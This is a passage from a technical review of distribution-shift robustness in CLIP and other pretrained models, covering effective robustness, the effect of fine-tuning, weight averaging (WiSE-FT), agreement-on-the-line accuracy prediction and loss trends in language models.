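where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both get 60% right, chance agreement is $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. An actual agreement of 66% would then give a $\kappa$ of 0.29. The measured values were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, far from the maximum of 1. Models that match people in accuracy still make rather different mistakes.

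These results are only weak evidence that web data caused the high scores. Two of the smaller vision transformers have almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The one pretrained on ImageNet's full labelled collection scored 47.1% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on LAION by the CLIP method scored 36.4%. The LAION model cuts pictures into coarser patches, which may explain part of the gap. Still, this comparison doesn't show the advantage that web-trained models have on sketches. The larger models with web pretraining did well, but they also differ from the other large models in size and training method.

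All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show how much harder LAION-C still is for current models than for people.

### What "out of distribution" can still mean

ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on LAION. Calling CLIP's score on sketches its "OOD accuracy" still treats ImageNet as the reference. This is misleading only if someone takes the score as evidence of how well CLIP classifies unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

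It has also become harder to say which training data a test set should be compared with. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that current models are trained in several stages, each with its own data. An input can be ordinary for one stage and unusual for another. For many models, outsiders can see only part of the pretraining data, or none of it.

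Some researchers therefore define unfamiliar pictures by how models respond to them rather than by what is in the training data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models that had been trained further on some styles of picture and tested them on another. A test picture's resemblance to the nearest LAION picture predicted accuracy only weakly. How well the model had matched the picture with its correct class name before the extra training predicted accuracy much better. They call pictures with a poor match "out-of-pretraining", and accuracy on these could be close to zero after the extra training.

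In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) used several CLIP-type models to pick out objects that are only weakly evident in a picture because they are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. People then checked the selection. Ten vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, did worse on these objects even when they belonged to common categories.

Both methods find real weaknesses and work for models whose training data are secret. But they nearly define an unfamiliar picture as one that models handle badly. Under that definition, models are almost guaranteed to do poorly on unfamiliar pictures, and a good score can't show that a model generalizes. ImageNet-A has a similar problem, because it contains only pictures that one network misclassified.

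A definition in terms of data avoids the circle, but each way of applying it has a price:

- Researchers can control the training data, as with LAION-Natural. The result is then about models trained for the purpose on tens of millions of pictures, and not about the models people use.
- They can collect new photographs after a model's training data were complete. This rules out duplicates, and it is why CLIP's developers could be sure that ObjectNet had none. It does not rule out familiar styles, objects or settings.
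- They can invent pictures that hardly anyone would upload. This works even for secret training data, but success on mosaics and stickers may say little about a new camera or a new hospital.

For models that are trained further before a test, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends starting from pretrained weights that leak less information about the test data. Choosing such weights requires knowing what the pretraining data contained.

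A test set can also lose its novelty after publication. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but *Back to Source* (2026), a study of models that adapt while in use, has already applied its distortions to several more image datasets. If enough of these images reach the web, later models will train on them even if no one chooses to include them.

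## Does the gain survive training on ImageNet?

CLIP's large departures from the baseline came from zero-shot models, which had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. People who have labelled pictures for a task normally train on them to make a model more accurate at that task, so Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP after training it on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Most of its effective robustness disappeared.

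### Nine points on ImageNet, none elsewhere

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" trained a linear probe on ImageNet using the features of its best CLIP model. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, equal to roughly three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the seven natural shifts fell slightly.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change |
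|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet, with ImageNet's class names | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |

The two video sets hardly changed. Only ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's procedure, shared in the gain, and even there the probe lost its effective robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this baseline to the models that Recht and colleagues had tested:

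$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{V2}})=0.9225\,\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})-0.4896.$$

The trend for standard ImageNet classifiers predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for the zero-shot model and 75.8% for the probe. Effective robustness therefore fell from 5.9 points to 0.1, although the probe classified more ImageNetV2 images correctly.

The robustness gain starts to shrink with very few labels. Radford and colleagues trained additional probes on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 pictures per class. These probes were more robust than ordinary ImageNet models, but their advantage faded as the number of pictures grew. With 16 pictures per class, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was clearly less robust.

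Both classifiers use the same features, so the difference must come from the last layer. The zero-shot model's last layer comes from the class names, while the probe's is trained on ImageNet pictures and can give weight to any pattern that separates the classes in those pictures, even one that holds nowhere else. Radford and colleagues raised this explanation but said they had no confident answer. Whatever the reason, CLIP's departure from the line depends on how people use the model as well as on its pretraining.

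### Robustness that peaks and then fades

Andreassen and colleagues at Google measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Most of their models were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are ResNets pretrained as ordinary classifiers. The largest pretraining set was JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million labelled images.

As the JFT models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose to a peak partway through and vanished by the end, while their accuracy on both test sets kept rising. In an invented example, a model goes from 70% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2 to 82% and 71.5%. The baseline predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy of 57.2% at the earlier stage and 71.3% at the later one, so the model's effective robustness drops from 5.8 points to 0.2 even though its ImageNetV2 accuracy rises by 8.5 points.

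Pretrained networks consistently showed such a peak, while networks trained from random weights never did. The pretrained networks included public versions of AlexNet and several ResNets, pretrained on ImageNet, which the team fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks. The learning rate, the loss function and the choice between training all layers or only the last made little difference. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a JFT model kept some effective robustness to the end of training.

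The same study tested Mania and Sra's guess that models depart from the linear trend because they make different mistakes. All the standard models in the collection misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test pictures. A JFT model at its peak got about 10% of these right, or 237 pictures from 198 classes, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Both had unusually high dominance probabilities, meaning that their mistakes often fell on different pictures from those of standard models. But CLIP's linear probe also made more unusual mistakes than standard models and had almost no effective robustness, so making different mistakes is not enough to lift a model off the trend.

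Andreassen and colleagues tried but failed to preserve the peak in effective robustness. One possible cause was that the model forgets what it learned in pretraining. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the model lost just as much effective robustness. Neither keeping the pretraining classes as outputs nor changing the order of easy and hard examples helped.

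### The outcome depends on the task

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet for three other tasks. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, these models were more accurate than models trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On wildlife camera photographs, they were on a higher line.

The team conjectured that ImageNet helps with cameras at new locations because it shows objects from many viewpoints, and that it helps less with satellite images because satellites always look down. Nobody tested this directly. The strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also seemed to affect the wildlife trend.

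ImageNet models can also classify CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning, because ImageNet's classes cover CIFAR-10's. When applied directly, the models followed a line closer to equal accuracy on the original and rebuilt test sets than the old trend line. Fine-tuning the same kind of model put it back on the old line, so the pattern seen in CLIP can occur without captions or web-scale data.

Ramanujan and colleagues asked which properties of the pretraining data produce the higher wildlife line. They fine-tuned models on about 130,000 wildlife-camera pictures of 182 species and scored them by macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

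| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 25,000 pictures instead of the full set | lower, but clearly better than no pretraining |
| 5,000 pictures | about the same as no pretraining |
| 5 broad classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000 | lower, but still better than no pretraining |
| only objects instead of only animals | about the same |
| a third as many subclasses in each class | none |
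| computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | much lower, but better than no pretraining |
| 150,000 realistic pictures from an image generator | same as equally many photographs |

Surprisingly, pretraining on objects worked as well as pretraining on animals, even though the task contains only animals. Diversity within a class also made no difference, although the team notes that this can't hold if every picture in a class is the same.

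Pretraining left a lasting benefit on the wildlife pictures, but web-scale pretraining added nothing beyond what ImageNet pretraining gave. Fine-tuned CLIP models fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet, even though OpenAI's CLIP models were trained on about 300 times as many pictures. Effective robustness had risen and then fallen during fine-tuning on ImageNet, but it didn't do so here.

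### Does fine-tuning damage good features?

A linear probe can't damage CLIP's features, but fine-tuning changes them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that it changes them unevenly. They analyse a model with two linear layers,

$$f(x)=v^{\top}Bx,$$

where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the last layer, or head. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ the correct outputs. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

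$$\nabla_B L=2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X.$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu=0$ and training never changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in the directions that the training data cover. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

In a small example, the true answer is $y=x_1+x_2$, and the model predicts $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. Pretraining has already produced the perfect feature, $b_1=b_2=1$, but every training example has $x_2=0$.

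- A linear probe changes only $v$. It finds $v=1$ and is right everywhere.
- Fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays constant at −1, so training ends at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$. The model fits all the training data, but $b_2$ is still 1, so for $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

The general theorem covers every moment of fine-tuning. For perfect pretrained features, it gives

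$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\;\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\;\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}.$$

Here $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on shifted data, $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much those data vary in the direction where they vary least, and $k$ is the number of features. $\theta$ is the largest angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data, and $w_\star$ holds the true weights. The distance between the starting head and the right one, $\varphi$, matters most. It is large when the starting head is random, and the bound disappears when it is zero.

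This suggests training a linear probe first and starting fine-tuning from its head, a method Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. In the example, the probe's head of $v=1$ already fits, so fine-tuning changes nothing. They compared the methods on ten shifts, and used a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) for the four ImageNet shifts. The last column averages ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and its LP-FT figure is derived from the study's overall averages.

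| Method | ID, all tasks | OOD, ten shifts | ImageNet | Four ImageNet shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 48.1% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 58.1% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 81.7% | 60.6% |

As the theorem predicts, stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even when the team used the shifted data to choose when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probes.

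The theory also predicts when fine-tuning should do better, and the experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set very close to the original, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the linear probe 82.7%. Fine-tuning also did better on a task with animal pictures when the pretrained features were worse.

Direct measurements of distortion are less clear. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted examples by 0.0167. Familiar examples moved more, as predicted, but in the idealised theory features outside the training directions don't move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features about 20 times less, which is better evidence that a good starting head protects them.

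However, a poor starting head can't be the whole explanation. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from CLIP's own zero-shot head in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, and fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy on five distribution shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, lets fine-tuning run as usual and then partly undoes it. If $\theta_0$ holds all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one, the final model has the weights

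$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the two. The team recommends $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. These are the results for the largest CLIP model:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Average of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
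| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 60.9% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 75.8% | 58.7% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 79.5% | 64.7% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 71.1% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beats both of its parents on every test set. This is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. The models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of picture it handles better. The table gives invented scores for two pictures of a tortoise:

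| Picture | Zero-shot: tortoise / sea turtle | Fine-tuned: tortoise / sea turtle | Average: tortoise / sea turtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| sketch | 9 / 4 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 5 |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 / 6 | 9 / 4 | 7 / 5 |

Each model gets one picture right, and their average gets both right because the more confident model outweighs the other. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in the real models. When the two models' predictions differed, the average matched the zero-shot model more often on most of the shifted sets, and the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

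When fine-tuning changes every layer, the argument no longer applies exactly, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points gives a network no better than guessing. Here, the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained network's weights, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Researchers had already seen such paths between networks that started from the same weights, but it isn't yet known why they exist or why accuracy on shifted pictures peaks partway along them.

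WiSE-FT also makes the result less dependent on training details. For fine-tuned CLIP models, changing the learning rate by a factor of ten altered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under shift by as much as 8, so ImageNet accuracy no longer reliably predicts accuracy under shift. Penalising the distance from the zero-shot weights did not match WiSE-FT, and the only method that did was another form of weight averaging, over the steps of training.

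The method preserves only part of the effective robustness. By Andreassen and colleagues' baseline, the averaged model scores 1.8 points higher on ImageNetV2 than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, compared with 5.9 points for the original zero-shot model. The averaged model is more accurate on both datasets, but its ImageNetV2 accuracy rose less than the baseline predicts from its gain on ImageNet.

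### Is there still a trade-off?

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found that full fine-tuning consistently raised ImageNet accuracy but substantially lowered accuracy under distribution shift, whatever the network design. Most earlier remedies helped, but none fully restored the pretrained model's accuracy under shift across designs. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives these scores for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. FLYP fine-tunes with CLIP's own contrastive loss.

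| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 73.0% | 49.6% | 71.4% | 48.1% |

On this smaller model, WiSE-FT recovers most of the loss on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but stays about 2.5 points below zero-shot CLIP on both. The clean win on the largest model therefore doesn't hold at every size.

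Progress since WiSE-FT has been slow by this measure. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reaches 82.9% on ImageNet with a model of the same size and beats WiSE-FT's average under shift by 0.2 points. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions and improves accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift, but its more advanced recipe still uses weight averaging. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that longer fine-tuning can worsen the damage, and proposes a loss that allows longer training without it.

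Adapting CLIP without labels has a different effect. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods that adjust the model or its predictions while it classifies test pictures. Twenty of them raised both ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy over four natural shifts. TPS, which adjusts the text vectors of the classes, did best on the shifts. It raised the shifted average from 57.2% to 63.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 70.3%. Measured against the same baseline as before, CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell only from 7.1 points to 6.4 with TPS.

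These methods gain far less on ImageNet than fine-tuning does, and they adapt to each shifted set at test time, so the two approaches aren't directly comparable. But the results show that CLIP's behaviour on ImageNet can be changed without making it worse elsewhere. The harm from fine-tuning seems to come from fitting ImageNet's labelled pictures closely.

Fine-tuning also doesn't always remove the whole advantage. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned 16 CLIP image encoders on ImageNet and found that average effective robustness over five distribution shifts fell but remained significant for almost all pretraining sets. Radford and colleagues had found that the advantage almost entirely disappeared after linear probing, but they compared CLIP with the best earlier ImageNet models, some of which had also trained on extra data.

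### What fine-tuning could have hidden

Before CLIP, other teams had trained image models on hundreds of millions of web pictures. Radford and colleagues point out that researchers commonly studied and released such models only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. If fine-tuning removes most of the effective robustness, those models could have had a gain like CLIP's that nobody measured. CLIP would have looked much less unusual if OpenAI had published only the linear probe.

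Andreassen and colleagues tested a BiT model trained on JFT, without any ImageNet training, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's by meaning. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same. BiT was older than CLIP and had learned from class labels, not captions. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, this kind of model returned to the trend line of earlier ImageNet classifiers.

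This is direct evidence for one family of models and one shifted test set. It doesn't settle the question for the Instagram models, though Radford and colleagues had also encouraged those models' developers to run such a test. The loss can also carry over to later tasks. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a BiT model on CIFAR-10, its robustness peaked about one point lower if it had first gone through an extra round of ImageNet training. Anyone who downloads only the ImageNet-tuned version of a model may therefore start with less robustness than its pretraining produced.

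## Which trends hold among web-trained models?

The old trend let researchers predict a classifier's accuracy on new photographs from its ImageNet score. Web-trained models broke that trend, but they may follow others. Researchers have looked for such trends in how often models agree, in the losses of language models and in model weights. Other studies have tested where the advantage of web training ends.

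### Predicting accuracy without labels

Fitting a trend line normally takes labelled pictures from the shifted set. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do without them. They measured how often two models $h$ and $h'$ give the same answer,

$$\mathrm{Agr}_D(h,h')=\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,h(x)=h'(x)\,],$$

which requires pictures but no labels. For many pairs of neural networks, they plotted agreement on the shifted pictures against agreement on the familiar ones, using probit axes. When the models' accuracies fell on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines nearly coincided.

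| Shift | Slope: accuracy / agreement | Offset: accuracy / agreement | $R^2$: accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.946 / 0.972 | −0.309 / −0.274 | 0.997 / 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 / 0.839 | −0.287 / −0.226 | 0.999 / 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to artificial fog | 0.834 / 0.870 | −0.228 / −0.239 | 0.995 / 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.952 / 0.954 | −0.163 / −0.121 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
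| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.700 / 0.411 | −0.037 / −0.094 | 0.738 / 0.424 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.263 / 0.226 |

The fitted agreement line gives an estimate of a model's accuracy on unlabelled pictures from its ID accuracy. For a model that scores 76% on ImageNet, the estimate for ImageNetV2 is 66.0%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 64.0%. On the datasets where the pattern held, the agreement line's estimates were off by two points or less on average.

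The accuracy and agreement lines need not match, because two models' accuracies don't determine how often they agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of the pictures can agree on anything from 60% of them, if they never err on the same picture, to 100%. Baek and colleagues found the match only among neural networks. Under artificial fog, the accuracies of nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the common line, but their agreements followed different lines. Nobody has explained why the match holds only for neural networks.

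The last two rows of the table cover the tumour slides and CIFAR-10.2. On the tumour slides, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line, so a user without labels can see from the agreement that a prediction of accuracy would be unreliable. On CIFAR-10.2, both fits are excellent, but the slopes differ by more than chance would explain, so a good fit does not guarantee that the slopes match.

### Pretrained models agree too much

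These networks were trained from scratch, often for hundreds of passes through the data. A web-trained model usually gets only light fine-tuning, so several copies fine-tuned from it may still make the same mistakes. If so, they would agree almost as often on shifted images as on familiar ones, even though their accuracy had dropped. The agreement line would then lie near the diagonal and predict almost no drop in accuracy.

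*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make the copies differ: starting the last layer from different random weights, shuffling the order of the training examples, and giving each copy a different tenth of the data. (A foundation model is a large pretrained model that people adapt to many tasks.) The table gives the predictions' average error as a percentage of the true score. The first column is for linear probes on a CLIP model trained on LAION, and the others are for fine-tuned language models.

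| What differed between the copies | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| choice of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only the random last layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The researchers have no theory for this.

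The researchers also combined fine-tuned versions of eleven language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, which were pretrained on different collections of text. All the models fell on one accuracy line, and the rates at which pairs of them agreed followed the same line. The researchers had expected separate lines, as with image models pretrained on different pictures, and they suspect that the text collections were more alike.

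With enough variety, the prediction errors ranged from 0.4% on one text task to 14.2% on ImageNet with corruptions. On ImageNetV2 the error was 8.4%, compared with 3.0% for a simpler method based on the models' confidence. These figures exclude the shifts on which the agreements did not fit a line well.

The method is also unreliable for comparing different pretrained models in the zero-shot setting, where CLIP departed furthest from the old trend.

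In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including agreement, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods ranked models well under artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

### Question answering repeats the CLIP story

Language models also learn from the web before being adapted to a task, so they are another place to look for trends. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as the counterpart to ImageNet. They compared each model's F1 score on SQuAD with its average F1 on 15 other question sets, whose texts range from film plots to medical articles. F1 measures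 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

Models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the usual way followed the same trend, whatever their design. Model size and two training methods meant to improve robustness had little effect on effective robustness. Models used without fine-tuning, either zero-shot or with in-context learning, lay well above the trend. In-context learning puts a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

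As with CLIP's linear probes, the advantage shrank with more training examples, and GPT models had lower effective robustness with 1,024 examples than with 16. The usual method adds a new last layer that marks the answer in the text. Models kept more of their robustness when Awadalla and colleagues instead fine-tuned them on a few examples to write the answer out, with no new layer. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' finding that a randomly initialized last layer makes fine-tuning more harmful, though Awadalla and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result.

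Shi and colleagues' objection about CLIP also applies here, because SQuAD is familiar data for the fine-tuned models but not for the zero-shot ones.

### Pretraining text sets the line for language models

Some of the researchers who had pruned LAION later ran a more controlled test on text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured loss instead of accuracy for more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. Loss is low when a model gives high probability to the text that follows. For test tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer to each question.

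For models trained on the same text, the losses on two datasets $x$ and $y$ followed a shifted power law,

$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that text can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit. Subtracting these minimum losses and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope $\kappa$, much as the probit scale straightens accuracies.

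The team then changed one factor at a time. Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, had a minor effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with a Mamba network. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the optimizer settings made almost no difference.

The next table shows models with about 420 million parameters after training on 8 billion tokens (pieces of text). FineWeb-Edu and C4 are collections of web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of sources, used here without its copyrighted parts. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a short passage. The validation column shows the average loss on five general collections of text.

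| Pretraining text | Design | Validation loss | Loss on five test tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

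The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Changing the model design while keeping the same training text changes the test loss by at most 0.16. MMLU accounts for more than four fifths of the 0.74 gap, and the C4 models do slightly better on HellaSwag. So no training text is best for every task, just as no source of web images was best on every shifted test set.

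The experiments are well controlled, but the models are small by current standards, and a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. For example, the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on one of the science tests, although their loss on it followed the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also note that some downloaded models did not fall on their curves, possibly because they used the same weights to embed tokens and to predict them.

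This seems to conflict with the finding that eleven language models shared one line despite their different pretraining text. Fine-tuning is a likely reason, since those models were all fine-tuned on the same task data and the models in *LLMs on the Line* were not. Training on task data also moved CLIP's linear probes back towards the ImageNet line. The two studies also differ in what they measured and in how much their text collections overlapped, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

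### Can a model's weights reveal its robustness?

Measuring any of these trends requires running the models on some data. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict robustness from the weights alone. It studies 116 pretrained models for text, images, speech, proteins and other kinds of data, with one shift for each group of models.

A network's weights form matrices, and each matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others. The amounts of stretching are its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, together called its spectrum. One way to summarise them is the stable rank,

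$$\mathrm{sr}(W)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The paper's theory concerns the stable rank of a model's features, which measures how evenly they spread across directions. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.2, and one with 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. If the features spread over many weak directions, a shift can disturb more of them, so accuracy should fall further. The researchers used statistics of the weights as proxies for this spread.

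Across all 116 models, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the drop in accuracy. The team then sorted the models into 15 groups by architecture and training strategy and chose the best statistic for each group. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, rose to 0.824. These are six of the groups:

| Models | Number | Statistic chosen | Correlation with the accuracy drop |
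|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-type, text | 16 | average size of the weight matrices | +0.71 |
| BERT-type, text | 10 | average stable rank | +0.81 |
| BERT-type, proteins | 11 | average stable rank | −0.89 |
| CLIP and SigLIP transformers | 6 | resemblance to a random matrix's spectrum | +0.75 |
| Swin transformers, labelled images | 8 | resemblance to a random matrix's spectrum | +0.89 |
| ResNet and ConvNeXt, labelled images | 7 | variation of stable rank between layers | −0.83 |

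BERT-type models learn by filling in missing words or missing parts of a protein sequence. A higher stable rank went with a larger loss of accuracy among the text models but a smaller loss among the protein models. Someone who used the text trend to choose a protein model would therefore pick the more fragile one.

The average correlation of 0.824 probably overstates how well the method predicts, because choosing the best of several statistics for each small group raises the correlation by chance. Four of the groups have only five models each, and with five models an unrelated statistic would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, 23% of the time. The number of parameters had an average correlation of 0.686, and it did at least as well as the chosen statistic in six groups, including the CLIP group.

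Bae and colleagues ran a fairer test on new families of models. They recorded the group, the statistic and the expected sign before evaluating each family. The sign was correct for all three families (brain recordings, DNA and proteins), which would happen one time in eight by guessing.

They also changed the weights of some models to concentrate the spectrum, which narrowed the gap between familiar and shifted accuracy by 24% while keeping 87.5% of the familiar accuracy. A narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement, because both accuracies can fall. For example, a model with 80% familiar accuracy and 60% shifted accuracy would end up at 70% and about 55%.

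### Robust to which kind of change?

An average over shifted test sets can hide differences between kinds of shift. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models that had not learned from image-text pairs. They used labels for what is unusual about each ImageNet test picture, such as an odd pose or an object that fills the frame. For each of ten factors, they plotted accuracy on the affected pictures against accuracy on all the pictures.

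CLIP models were above the common trend on six factors, including unusual colour, shape, texture and size. They were below it on pose and on objects only partly in view, and about level on background. Trends again differed by the source of the training data. Models trained on LAION did better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's own data did better with unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on LAION collections of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs all followed the same trend.

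Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet models of the same four designs. The CLIP models showed their usual gain in effective robustness on natural shifts, but averaged 11.8% below the ImageNet models on synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks.

CLIP had lost its advantage on these tests, but that average deficit does not show that it was unusually fragile. The same four CLIP models were already 15.7 points behind on average on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness as comparable and its relative robustness as lower.

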